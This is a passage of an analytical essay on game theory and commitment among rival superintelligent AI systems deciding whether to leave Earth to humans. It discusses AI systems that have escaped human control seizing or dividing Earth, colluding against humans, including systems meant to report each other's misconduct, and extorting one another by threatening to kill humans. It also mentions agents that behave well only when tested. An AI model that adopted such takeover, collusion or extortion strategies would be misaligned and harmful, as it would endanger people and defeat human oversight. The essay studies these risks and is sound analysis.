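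Rivals may choose different methods, but Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the proof-searching and simulating programs cooperate with each other. One version of the proof-searching program looks for a proof of the weaker claim that if it respects Earth, the other program will too. This follows directly from the code of the simulating program, which either respects Earth outright or copies what the other program does in the simulation. The proof-searching program therefore respects Earth, and so does the simulating program.

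PrudentBot is harder to satisfy. The simulating program respects Earth 5% of the time even against an always-seize program. If PrudentBot requires proof that the simulating program would seize more than 95% of the time against such a program, the test fails and PrudentBot seizes. One badly chosen threshold can therefore cause conflict between two designs that each avoid conflict with programs of the same design. Copy matching isn't compatible with any of the other designs.

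### Which outcomes can programs sustain?

The folk theorem for program games gives a general answer. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce a given set of payoffs if and only if the payoffs meet two conditions:

- They are feasible, meaning that the players can produce them on average by some combination of moves, with each player randomising separately.
- They are individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least its minimax value. This is the most it can get when the others do whatever hurts it most.

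The theorem also restricts which programs players may submit, to avoid problems with programs that never finish. Its proof uses copy matching, in which each program plays its assigned part if the others are the agreed programs, and punishes otherwise.

In the Earth game, the worst B can do to A is seize Earth, and A's best reply then gives A 99.5. The minimax value is therefore 99.5 for each system. Mutual respect gives both systems 100, so programs can sustain it. But under the theorem, they can also sustain many other outcomes. Suppose A's program seizes Earth 40% of the time and B's always respects it. A averages 100.4 and B averages 99.6. B has no reason to switch programs, because A's program would then seize Earth with certainty, leaving B with at most 99.5. A's program could seize Earth up to 50% of the time, at which point B would average 99.5 and lose nothing by switching. A pair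 of programs that always seize Earth is also an equilibrium.

The theorem therefore shows that mutual respect is possible, but it gives no reason to expect it. Oesterheld told Filan that he had very mixed feelings about folk theorems because they allow many bad outcomes along with the good ones. The minimax condition also protects only the players, A and B, and sets no minimum payoff for the humans on Earth. If the two systems could divide the planet without fighting, an agreement to do so would also meet the theorem's conditions.

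### Three systems and shared randomness

With three systems, each program has two rivals to check. Copy matching extends easily to this case, but simulation does not. If each run has a 95% chance of starting two more, it starts 1.9 on average, so the number of runs nearly doubles at every level. Cooper and colleagues calculate the chance that such a process ever finishes, which is only about 5% in this case.

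The solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below e and uses this count as the current round number in an imaginary repeated game. To find out what the other programs did in earlier rounds, it simulates those programs with the first few numbers removed from the list. Every simulation then stops at the same point in the list. The programs must store results they have calculated, because otherwise the repeated work would still make the average running time infinite.

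With this shared list, Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem. Their programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax value, including average payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

Shared randomness also closes the small gap in the two-system Earth game. Suppose A's program respects Earth until it sees a seizure in an earlier round and seizes in every round after that. B considers seizing from some round onwards. If play reaches that round, there is a 5% chance that it is the real one, in which case B gains 1. There is a 95% chance that the real round comes later, when both systems seize and B loses 0.5. On average B changes its payoff by

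0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.425,

so it does better by respecting Earth. B could try to hide its plan by using private random numbers instead of the shared ones. The programs of Cooper and colleagues therefore check whether a simulated rival has consulted private numbers, and can punish it for doing so.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared list, programs that learn about one another only by running one another cannot sustain every outcome that the original folk theorem allows. Their example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who cheats can get 14, unless each of the other two hires a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

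Suppose the first pirate's program cheats with probability 3/4, using private random numbers. The other two programs simulate it with their own random numbers, so each detects cheating at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other. Both therefore hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. In the remaining 7/16 the first pirate averages 13, since it gets 14 when it cheats and 10 when it doesn't. Its overall average is

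9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75,

which beats the 10 it would get by cooperating. The other two pirates could punish by cheating as well, but that would still leave the first with more than 10.

This matters for an Earth reserve if punishing a strong system takes two others acting together. If two programs each simulate the strong system, they might reach different conclusions about whether it will seize Earth, leaving one to fight alone. The punishers don't need to coordinate if the effects of everyone's moves add up separately. In that case, Cooper and colleagues show that simulation without shared randomness can sustain all feasible payoffs above the minimax values. They leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain for two players.

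Cooper and colleagues suggest that each party include a secretly chosen random number in its program, and that the programs combine these numbers to generate the shared list. No party could control the list as long as the others chose at random. But a list generated from finite numbers has a last possible round. A program that detected this round could rule out being in a simulation and seize Earth without any risk that another program had predicted this. Longer numbers make the last round harder to find and less likely to occur. The parties would also have to agree on the value of e and on how to read the list, which requires some of the advance coordination that simulation was meant to avoid.

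### What code does not reveal

In the Earth game, both systems know all the payoffs. Real rivals might not know how many weapons or hidden factories the other has, and Fearon listed such private information among the main causes of war. Reading a rival's decision program doesn't necessarily reveal these facts. B might learn exactly how A would respond to a seizure and still misjudge how much damage that would do.

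*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program games to players with private information. Players can disclose this information credibly, and can make disclosure conditional on what the others' programs would do. Without such a condition, a system might be unwilling to reveal its strength first, because its rival could use the information and reveal nothing in return. A conditional program removes this risk by disclosing only to a rival whose program would disclose too.

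In the construction Cooper and colleagues describe, the program has a small chance of following the agreed plan immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all its opponents, follows the plan if they do, and punishes whichever one deviates. A shared random device makes the simulations stop together. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a variant of the folk theorem for this setting. The result still depends on a credible means of disclosure. A system that can hide a factory from inspectors can also leave it out of what it discloses, and the program could not detect the omission.

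### What the theorems assume

All these theorems assume that each program already has an accurate copy of the other's code. Barasz and colleagues identify this "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" as the most artificial part of their setup. Their answer to whether intelligent and rational agents will therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is "no, not yet."

The code a system shows must be the code it runs. If A shows B the proof-searching program but runs one that always seizes, B's program finds its proof and respects Earth, and A gets 101. The proof is valid, but it is about a program A isn't running, and the theorems give B no way to detect the substitution.

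The program must also determine everything the system does that bears on the promise. In the game, the program's output is the system's only move. A real AI system might also control factories, spacecraft and other AI systems. If any of these could act on Earth without going through the program, A could use them to seize Earth even if its program chose to respect it. The program would also need a precise definition of seizure, which the game represents with a single word.

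Finally, a system must be unable to change its program afterwards. The game ends after one move, but an Earth reserve would have to last as long as the systems could threaten Earth. If A can replace its program once B has committed, A faces the original choice between 100 and 101, and it seizes. The same holds if A can delete the program, ignore its output or hand control to a successor that never adopted it.

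Systems may be unable or unwilling to show each other their code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that the resulting commitments may be incompatible. Oesterheld told Filan that parties may not want to release all their secrets, and that in practice they would usually see only part of each other's code. In the Earth game, a system that refused to show its code would give its rival no code to match, simulate or prove anything about. A cautious rival would then seize Earth, and the secretive system would score at most 99.5, at least half a point less than under mutual respect. It would still keep its code private if it valued its secrets more than the points it lost.

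## Would AI systems able to bind themselves choose to protect humans?

The Earth game gave each AI system two choices, to respect the planet or to seize it. It left out a third, dividing the planet peacefully, which would leave both systems better off than a reserve would. Binding promises let rivals carry out whichever deal they like best. Whether humans benefit depends on how much any of the rivals cares about them, and on how much that rival would have to give up to win over or deter the others.

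### Humans are not players

The folk theorem for program games guarantees A and B at least 99.5 each in the Earth game. Humans have no guaranteed minimum because they submit no program, so an equilibrium in which everyone on Earth dies can meet the theorem's conditions.

Other folk theorems have the same gap. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) notes that they all reach roughly the same conclusion. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces conditional commitment from a 1971 book by Howard to a 2010 folk theorem. Howard let only one player at a time make its move depend on the other's, while the 2010 theorem covers commitment devices in general. Replacing code with contracts, or one encounter with repeated ones, therefore adds no protection for people outside the game.

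Even if humans did submit a program, the theorem would guarantee them only what they could secure if A and B both tried to leave them as badly off as possible. Two systems strong enough to take the planet could leave humans with nothing, so an outcome that left people a single island would be above the guaranteed minimum. To raise that minimum, humans would need something they could withhold or destroy, such as the factories and power stations that AI systems still depend on in the early period.

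In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that humans can't join coordination schemes between superintelligences because humans can't reason reliably about such systems' code. He expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum essay, argues that superintelligences able to specify their own values exactly might design a common successor to pursue a weighted sum of those values, and give it all their resources. It says humans couldn't join this agreement, because they don't know how to specify their values or check whether the successor shares them. One of the AI systems could teach them, but that would only add another party to share the gains with.

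The essay also has a version that needs no exotic technology, in which a tribe tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. The nations hate each other, but their envoys meet constantly and see the tribe only occasionally. Each nation uses the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip with the other, until both know about the scheme and settle at the tribe's expense.

A commenter replied that colonial powers mostly fought each other, with local peoples on different sides. The commenter argued that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and that their choice of colonial allies probably mattered. The commenter also expects AI systems that partly share human values to form a coalition around those values, and the remaining systems to ally in response. On either account, people who are not part of the negotiations get only what some negotiating power has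 a reason to give them.

### Dividing Earth pays both systems more

Now suppose each system in the Earth game has another option, Divide, which means taking half of Earth and leaving the other half to its rival. If both divide, each gets 100.5. If one divides while the other respects Earth, the divider gets 100.5 and the other gets 99.5, because its rival is now slightly stronger. If one divides and the other tries to seize everything, they fight and get 99.5 each.

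| | B respects | B seizes | B divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A respects** | 100, 100 | 99, 101 | 99.5, 100.5 |
| **A seizes** | 101, 99 | 99.5, 99.5 | 99.5, 99.5 |
| **A divides** | 100.5, 99.5 | 99.5, 99.5 | 100.5, 100.5 |

Humans keep Earth in only one of the nine cells. Copy-matching programs can still sustain that outcome, because a system that submitted anything else would earn at most 99.5. But each system gets half a point more under an agreed partition, where both divide, than under the reserve.

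Divide also beats Respect whatever the rival does, by 0.5 if the rival respects or seizes Earth and by 1 if it divides. A system that expects its rival to notice this can assume the rival won't choose Respect. Divide is then never worse than Seize, and it is better if the rival also divides.

The partition doesn't require either system to read the other's code. If A expects B to divide, A gets 100.5 by dividing and 99.5 by doing anything else, so a plain announcement could be enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result. If a pair of moves is an equilibrium in the original game, then submitting programs that make those moves and ignore everything else is also an equilibrium, no matter how much the programs can learn about each other.

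Unlike a partition, a reserve would not survive failed inspection. Duclaux and colleagues also consider players who can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the rival but makes a different move. If both players can do this, and neither randomises over programs, they can sustain only outcomes that were already equilibria without programs. In the Earth game, this rules out the reserve and leaves partition or war.

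The partition is this secure partly because, under the invented payoffs, a system gains nothing by attacking a rival that divides. If a system could gain by a surprise attack on the other's half, the two would be back in a prisoner's dilemma and would need binding commitments to keep their shares. They could make those commitments with the same kinds of program they could use for a reserve.

Sharing a planet might also cause friction that a boundary in space would avoid, since two systems on Earth would use the same air, oceans and orbits. If the friction lowered each system's payoff by more than half a point, both would prefer the reserve even if they cared nothing for humans. In the game, this is the best purely selfish argument for a reserve, but it depends on an amount of friction that is hard to estimate and that capable systems would try to reduce.

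Greater openness between AI systems could also work against humans. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion, for example between AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misconduct to humans. In their experiments, programs that could learn more about each other could generally sustain more cooperation. More cooperation also emerged when higher-scoring programs spread through a population. With eight programs that could read each other fully, every simulated population ended up cooperating completely. In the two-move Earth game, this cooperation saves the planet, but once the systems can divide Earth, it may help them divide it instead.

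### What a system that cares about humans could buy

Suppose A gains an extra w if humans keep Earth, which happens only if both systems respect the reserve. The reserve is then worth 200 + w to the two systems together and the partition is worth 201, so the reserve is worth more only if w is greater than 1.

B still prefers the partition, because it gets 100.5 from dividing and 100 from the reserve. A can change this by giving B some of its resources in space. With w = 3 and a payment of 1, both systems prefer the reserve:

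| Outcome | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both divide Earth | 100.5 | 100.5 | 201 |
| Both respect Earth, no payment | 103 | 100 | 203 |
| Both respect Earth, A pays B 1 | 102 | 101 | 203 |

Any payment between 0.5 and 2.5 would leave both better off than the partition. If w were only 0.8, A would pay at most 0.3 and B would accept no less than 0.5, so there would be no deal. The condition is also harder to meet if B has the opposite preference and gains an extra v from controlling humans on a divided Earth, because w must then be greater than 1 + v.

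The two systems need binding commitments for this trade. If A pays first, B can take the payment and then seize Earth, which gives it 102 instead of 101. If A is due to pay afterwards, it can keep the money and get 103 instead of 102. Copy-matching programs solve both problems. If both programs match the agreed texts, both systems leave Earth alone and A pays; otherwise, they divide Earth. A system that submitted any other program would get at most 100.5, so neither does. The prospect of dividing Earth is enough to deter them, so they don't have to threaten war.

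Commitments can also matter when both systems care about humans. Suppose each system gains the same amount, w, from humans keeping Earth, and neither pays the other.

| Value of w to each system | Which deal do they prefer? | Would the reserve hold without commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Partition | No |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Reserve | No, because seizing Earth from a respectful rival pays 101 |
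| Above 1 | Reserve | Yes, if each expects the other to respect Earth |

In the middle row, the systems want to spare humans but can't trust each other to do so. The programs that read each other's code would help most here. Even in the last row, a system that expects its rival to divide Earth does better by dividing too, so the two have to coordinate.

Late in the expansion into space, a reserve could take up only a tiny share of an AI system's income. If two equal systems share the Sun's output, half of Earth's light is worth about 0.45 billionths of each system's income. A system that cares about humans would have to give up its own half and compensate its rival for the other half, which would take at least 0.9 billionths of its income. A system willing to give up one billionth of its income for humans could just manage this. With three equal systems, the total would be about 1.35 billionths,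 which is more than it would be willing to give up.

Buying a rival's restraint may therefore take far fewer resources than punishing breaches that are hard to detect. This assumes that the sale binds the rival. Otherwise, the buyer would also have to police the rival.

Early on, Earth holds nearly all industry, so A would have to offer B much more and has little in space to offer. It would have to promise a share of what it expects to own later, a bargain that also appears in fiction about rival AI systems. B would then have to rely on A's promise until A handed over that share. Humans would have to rely on both systems, which made their promises only to each other and could agree to cancel them.

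### Would a general rule protect the defenceless?

An AI system might protect humans as part of a rule it applies to everyone. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (August 2026), Glass studied how such rules compete. In the ordinary dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has to accept. In Glass's version, each strategy is a short document in plain English. A language model reads both players' documents and works out whether the dictator shares equally or takes everything.

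Each of nine strategies played against every strategy, including a copy of itself, as both dictator and recipient. Two other language models matched the original one on 97.5% and 96.3% of the 81 decisions. Glass found two stable populations when successful strategies became more common. The table gives each strategy's rule and its share of each population.

| Strategy | When it shares | Share where givers die out | Share where givers are protected |
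|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Always | About 0 | 16.8% |
| Selfish | Never | About 0 | About 0 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's decisions depend on whom it meets | About 0 | About 0 |
| Anti-exploiter | If the recipient seems cooperative or kind | About 0 | 16.8% |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | About 0 | 16.8% |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient practises reciprocity | One third | About 0 |
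| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | One third | 30.0% |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient cooperates but isn't "overly generous" | One third | 0.8% |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with Generous | About 0 | 18.8% |

In the scoring, an amount v is worth ln(1 + v), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. With 60 units at stake, a dictator that shares gets ln 31 instead of ln 61, a loss of about 0.68. The recipient gains ln 31, or about 3.43. This gain is about 5.07 times the dictator's loss, a ratio Glass calls the exchange rate. A strategy therefore gains overall by sharing with five others if this leads one more to share with it.

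The exchange rate also determines when protectors such as Chivalry deter exploitation. A strategy gains 0.68 by taking from an unconditional giver, and loses 3.43 for each protector that refuses to share with it as a result. Exploitation therefore pays only if

number of givers exploited > 5.07 × number of protectors.

One protector is enough to deter a strategy that could exploit five givers, but not one that could exploit six.

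Glass ran the competition from 2,000 random starting mixtures, with strong selection for high scores. The unconditional givers died out in 79.6% of cases and survived under protection in the other 20.4%. Cooperation coalition usually wins because it profits from taking from Generous and others that share too freely. To overcome this advantage, Chivalry has to start with roughly 10% of the population plus 1.3 times the coalition's share. Total welfare across all strategies is only 0.3% lower where the givers survive.

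Goodwill didn't reliably help the givers either. Glass modelled authors who choose strategies to raise total welfare instead of their own score. When these made up about 11% of authors and the rest were selfish, the population that protected givers was no longer stable. Punishing those who give to takers can raise total welfare because it leaves the takers with less to live on. An AI system with broadly benevolent aims might therefore choose not to protect the defenceless.

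Programs that search for proofs can also exploit generosity. Duclaux and colleagues proved Critch, Dennis and Russell's conjecture that when the suspicious program and the generous program have the same search limit, the suspicious one defects and the generous one cooperates. In the Earth game, a system that ran the generous program would therefore lose Earth to a rival that ran the suspicious one.

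The analogy between Generous and humans fails because Generous also takes turns as dictator, which humans under an Earth reserve would never do. A strategy that shares with Generous gives up 0.68 and receives 3.43 when their roles reverse, so it profits from keeping Generous in the population. Glass writes that a player's standing in the game depends partly on having "some potential to occupy the dictator role", which humans would have lost.

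Protectors in the tournament also lose nothing by punishing. One that refuses to share keeps all 60 units, so it earns 0.68 more than it would by sharing. But a system that punished a strong rival over Earth would have to fight it or give up trade with it. The results also depend on diminishing returns. If an AI system valued each new galaxy as much as the last, sharing would no longer increase total utility.

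Still, the rule for protectors suggests that a few systems could protect humans without a war by refusing to trade with any rival that took Earth. At a late stage, that penalty might be large enough to deter the rival. But the protectors would lose the trade too, so they would need a reason to impose the penalty.

### Threatening Earth to get paid

A system that can bind itself to leave Earth alone can also bind itself to attack Earth unless a rival pays. If A values humans keeping Earth at w = 3 and the alternative is partition, A will pay B up to 2.5 for a reserve. If B instead commits to seizing the whole planet unless A pays, refusing leads to a war that leaves A with 99.5, so A would pay up to 3.5. Without that commitment, A could refuse and expect B to back down, because B would get more from dividing Earth (100.5) than from the war (99.5).

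B could demand more by threatening something worse. If A would count the deaths of everyone on Earth as a further loss of 10, it would give up to 13.5 to prevent them. B could make this threat even if it had no use for the planet. Threatening humans would gain B nothing if no AI system cared about them, so the same concern that makes it possible to trade for a reserve also gives B a reason to threaten humans.

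*Conditional strategy equilibrium* credits the general idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by irreversibly committing to a conditional choice as a threat. It also cites Brams's later distinction between deterrent and compellent threats. Promising to retaliate against anyone who attacks Earth is a deterrent threat, while threatening to harm Earth unless paid is a compellent one. Both are promises to do harm under a stated condition, so a technology that supports one is likely to support the other.

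Leskelä is more hopeful in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*. Proving that a commitment is real often takes work from both sides. A partner in a mutually beneficial deal has reason to do that work, but the target of a threat has reason to refuse, because a threat it can't verify is less effective. Leskelä compares the extorter to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* similarly suggests that most conditional commitment devices in society need the consent of several parties, and that conditional commitments are typically much harder to make alone.

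Leskelä makes an exception for tripwires and other simple devices, which suit threats better than promises. This is a serious problem for Earth, because B might find it easier to prove that it will carry out a threat to destroy the planet than that it will keep a promise to leave it alone. Earth's location is known, and a weapon set to fire at it unless payments arrive would need little explanation. The terms of a reserve, however, would have to specify how much dimming of the Sun is acceptable and what counts as improper influence over governments.

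Refusing to examine threats could also harm A, because A has to inspect B's program to verify the reserve and will find any threat B has put there. A could use a copy-matching program to reject the threat, but the result would be partition or war, and humans lose Earth in both.

A could also bind itself never to give in to threats. If B learns this before making its threat, B gains nothing by making it. But if A binds itself to refuse and B binds itself to follow through before either learns what the other has done, B carries out the threat. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, compares this danger in its research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

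The agenda suggests more careful commitments, in which a system carries out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. In the Earth game with w = 3, a payment of 1.5 would give each system 101.5 and divide the gain over partition equally. Both could commit to accepting that split. The method fails if they disagree about what split is fair or estimate the payoffs differently.

Another proposal in the agenda is a surrogate goal, a harmless target that a system adopts to draw threats away from what it really values. A might commit to treating the destruction of a barren asteroid as seriously as the loss of Earth. If the asteroid were slightly easier to threaten, B would threaten it instead, and if negotiations failed, B would destroy the asteroid rather than Earth. For this to work, B would have to believe that A would give in as readily to save the asteroid as to save Earth, and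 A might still lose resources to extortion. But humans would be safer even if the two systems never learned to bargain well.

Leskelä adds that if AI systems build a shared overseer to verify their commitments, they could include a basic rule against using it for extortion. They would have a selfish reason, since any of them could become a victim. The rule would cover a threat to harm Earth in order to extort A, because A is one of the participants. It wouldn't stop two systems from asking the overseer to certify an agreement to divide the planet.

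## What could bind an AI system too complex to read as code?

The programs in the Earth game were a few lines long, and each had a rule that a rival could read, run or prove something about. Today's AI systems have no such rule, so rivals like them would need other ways to bind themselves. The most powerful candidate is a new AI system with authority over all the rivals.

### Why a neural network has no rule to read

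A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, from the layer before it and computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The function f is simple and fixed; a common choice replaces negative results with zero. The w's and b are the network's weights, and a large network has many billions of them. They are set by training rather than written by hand. Training starts from random values and gradually adjusts them over an enormous number of examples until the network performs well.

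The code that does this arithmetic is short and readable, but it would be the same for a system that spared Earth and for one that seized it. Only the weights would differ, and no particular weight means "respect Earth". A proof-searching program would have to prove a theorem about billions of numbers that covers every situation the network might meet.

In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä compares the problem to neuroscience. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet years of work have mostly failed to explain how they produce its behaviour. A reader replied that researchers have a map of the worm's connections but not their strengths, so they can't run the worm as a program. Rival AI systems could run exact copies of one another, but working out what a copy intends may be much harder.

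Weights are also easy to change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A little more training could also undo what a system had learned about leaving Earth alone.

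Leskelä sorts the alternatives to readable code into six groups. An ideal commitment device would suit many kinds of promise, work for many AI designs and cost less than the value of the deals it made possible. None of the six groups clearly meets all three criteria.

| Device | What it binds | What holds the promise in place | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign for transparency | A system's own decision process | A new design that rivals can read | Preparations made before the redesign |
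| Reputation | Conduct in general | The loss of later deals | A prize worth more than all later deals |
| Automatic device | One kind of action, such as firing a weapon | A machine with a fixed trigger | False signals, or a second machine without the trigger |
| Delegation | A representative with different incentives | The representative's training | The principal acting without it |
| Chain of trust | Two systems that can't read each other | Go-betweens that can read both | A go-between that errs or lies |
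| Shared arbitrator | All the parties to a deal | A more capable system that checks or punishes | Sabotage of its design, or its cost |

### Rebuilding a system so that rivals can read it

A superhuman AI system might understand intelligence well enough to rebuild itself in a simpler form, and it would have a motive to do so if readable systems got better deals. Some interpretability researchers think this is easier than it sounds, because many different models perform about equally well on a given prediction task, and some of them are probably simple enough to understand. Leskelä doubts that the argument extends to general intelligence, especially when systems are competing and slower designs lose.

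Even if redesign worked, it might come too late for Earth, because a reserve most needs binding promises early. The first very capable systems would be as opaque as today's, and only their successors could make readable promises.

An honest rebuilt system could also be part of a deception, because its predecessor could have hidden a factory or launched a separate system before the redesign. The new design would show no trace of either. Making only part of a system readable has a similar flaw. Suppose rivals can read the module that decides where mining craft go, and it rejects every request to send them to Earth. The rest of the system could still get craft there by giving that module false coordinates.

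### Reputation and the price of a broken promise

Reputation weakens as the stakes rise, but one reader of Leskelä's essay thought the problem partly corrects itself. If honesty in small matters proved nothing, systems that planned to cheat would stop bothering to be honest in them, and such honesty would become informative again. The same reader suggested that parties could aim to settle the important questions through many small dealings. For example, rivals might move their industry off Earth one region at a time, so that no single betrayal would gain much.

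Patell and Guest show why most signals of good faith fail when the prize is large. In their model, state A will soon have overwhelming power. A gains V from crushing state B if it is aggressive, and nothing if it is restrained. B can't tell which type A is, and it can start a preventive war now that would leave each side worse off by c. Before B decides, A can commit to a penalty, m, that it will incur only if it later attacks.

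An aggressive A holds back only if V, its gain from attacking, is no more than the penalty m. Suppose V is 50, A offers a penalty of 20, and without the offer B would start a war that costs A 10 (c). An aggressive A would make the offer, because it could avoid that war, attack later, pay the penalty and still gain 30. B therefore can't tell from the offer whether A is aggressive. Money that A spends regardless of what it does later is no better, because it doesn't change A's later choice.

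B doesn't need certainty, however. If B would lose 100 by being crushed, it does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of that below 10%. Measures that lowered its estimate from 15% to 8% would prevent the war. Patell and Guest think that real governments would doubt whether such dominance was possible, so several modest measures together might reassure them. They suggest public promises, officials with a record of restraint, and more congressional control over first strikes and covert action.

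Humans would be in B's position while they could still shut down the data centres of a growing AI system. They would have more to lose than B does in this example, so even a small remaining chance of betrayal might justify a shutdown. The system would also have no Congress or voters to restrain it.

### Machines that carry out the promise

Some devices, such as escrow, would work even if nobody cared about reputation. An escrow holder keeps something valuable and destroys or confiscates it if the depositor breaks a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could house AI chips as collateral in a country it doesn't control and keep using them remotely. Money would work less well, because an aggressive state could wait until it got the money back if the return date were fixed, and a sum that looks large today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI.

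A deposit would deter an AI system from breaching an Earth reserve only if the expected loss of the deposit outweighed the gain from the breach. Late in the expansion into space, Earth's sunlight is worth about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of solar income, so a deposit of a billionth of that income would suffice if the holder detected at least 45% of breaches. Early on, when a breach could double a system's industry, the system would have to deposit everything it owned, even if detection were certain. The system might also recapture the deposit while attacking Earth, although it would have to hit both targets at once.

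An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It has to determine who attacked first, and both its owner and its enemies have reasons to deceive it. A geographical limit is easier to implement because the weapon only has to determine its own position. Such limits suit an Earth reserve unusually well, since much of what the reserve covers is a place. Rivals could build missiles and mining craft that shut down near Earth. These limits wouldn't stop a system from shading the Sun or controlling governments through persuasion, and they would fail if anyone secretly built craft without them.

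Patell and Guest also consider devices that punish automatically, such as a switch that cuts the power to a state's military data centres when sensors detect that it has launched a first strike. A rival could fake the evidence to cripple an innocent state. The device could also be triggered by accident. Leskelä notes that unusual weather has contributed to incidents in which nuclear weapons were nearly launched by mistake.

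Software can automate simpler promises. A smart contract is a program that makes payments when stated conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that such contracts need a reliable digital source of information about physical events. A contract could hold one AI system's payment to another for leaving Earth alone, but it would depend on sensors to establish whether the other had done so. Chan and colleagues add that if a commitment consists of a change to an AI agent's weights, the agent's user may be able to escape the commitment by shutting the agent down.

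### Delegates that follow a treaty

Someone who can't make a credible promise can sometimes appoint a representative who can. Leskelä gives the example of a manager whose job is to keep a company in a market regardless of profit. A competitor is then less likely to drive the company out with a threat. Similarly, an AI system could give control of its operations near Earth to a delegate that values leaving Earth alone.

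Its rivals would have to believe that the delegate had those values, but a delegate that is also a large network could be as hard to read as the system that made it. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. A more general system would probably still have to carry out the agreement, and it could act without its delegate.

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose such delegates for states. Each agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. States could then trust each other's agents with fewer intrusive inspections. The treaty would also constrain what agents do without instructions. Otherwise, an agent might break it to help its government, which could deny having ordered the breach.

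In the simplest version, the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts:

1. It looks for ways in which its goal or plan might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other law or the rulings of an arbitration body that the treaty names.
4. It estimates the likelihood of a breach and refuses if the risk is above an agreed limit.

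The limit matters a great deal if one breach could be irreversible. An agent that accepts a 1% risk of a breach on each of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one.

AI systems already have some skill at this work. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The scores ranged from average to superior, but judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. In another experiment, by legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary law but didn't follow that method, searching the general literature instead of examining what states had done.

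Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge this gap between stated and actual reasoning, among other weaknesses. Agents may also favour their own government's interpretation, or behave well only when they recognise a test. Each state would also have to check that the other was still running the agreed version. One response is to test the agents until all parties accept their answers, much as people judge a court by its record without knowing what its judges were thinking.

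Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the reasoning step "merely advanced prompt engineering". They argue that a language model predicts likely text, so the designers are only hoping it will produce a refusal. They would rather limit what the agent can do by restricting its access to other software and confining it to a sealed-off part of a computer.

Access controls are a stronger safeguard than a trained habit of refusing. If an agent can't reach launch controls, its reasoning about launches hardly matters. But access controls need a rule that ordinary software can apply. They could keep an agent away from mining equipment on Earth, but they couldn't determine whether its advice to a minister amounted to control of the ministry. A reserve would need access controls to prevent breaches like mining, and something like legal judgement to identify breaches like political control.

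Only someone with enough control over an AI system could install either safeguard. States could install them on systems they still controlled. Once systems had escaped human control, they would have to install the safeguards on one another. Even with a safeguard installed, a system that refused to attack Earth could invent a technology that somebody else used for an attack. Patell and Guest raise this problem for any promise that covers only what AI systems do themselves.

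### From go-betweens to a shared arbitrator

Two systems that can't read each other may both trust a third. Leskelä imagines that A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their history together. A and C can then make agreements through B. The Myerson value, a formula from game theory, gives a larger share of the gains to players who connect others, so B could expect to gain from its position.

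Payment also gives B a reason to approve deals it hasn't checked properly. Longer chains are even less reliable. If each of five links holds 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain holds only 59% of the time. Humans could in principle join a chain through an AI system they trusted, but they would be relying on its report about everyone else.

If no suitable go-between exists, the parties could build one. Leskelä's arbitrator would have far more computing power than any of them and probably no goals beyond checking their promises. Because they would build it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. The arbitrator would study each system's origins, history and small inconsistencies for signs that it intends to cheat, since even a much more capable mind might be unable to read that intention from the weights.

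The arbitrator would take a lot of resources, and it would have to keep growing as the parties grew. It would be worth building only if the parties gained more from the deals it made possible than they put into it. Leskelä suggests that they might need it only during an unstable early period, until they had made most of the valuable agreements. A temporary arbitrator would be enough for an Earth reserve only if the agreements held without it afterwards.

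An arbitrator that only verifies promises leaves the parties to act on what it finds. A joint enforcer would also punish breaches itself. Rivals might see an attack on Earth and have no reason of their own to respond, but the enforcer's designers could make responding part of its purpose.

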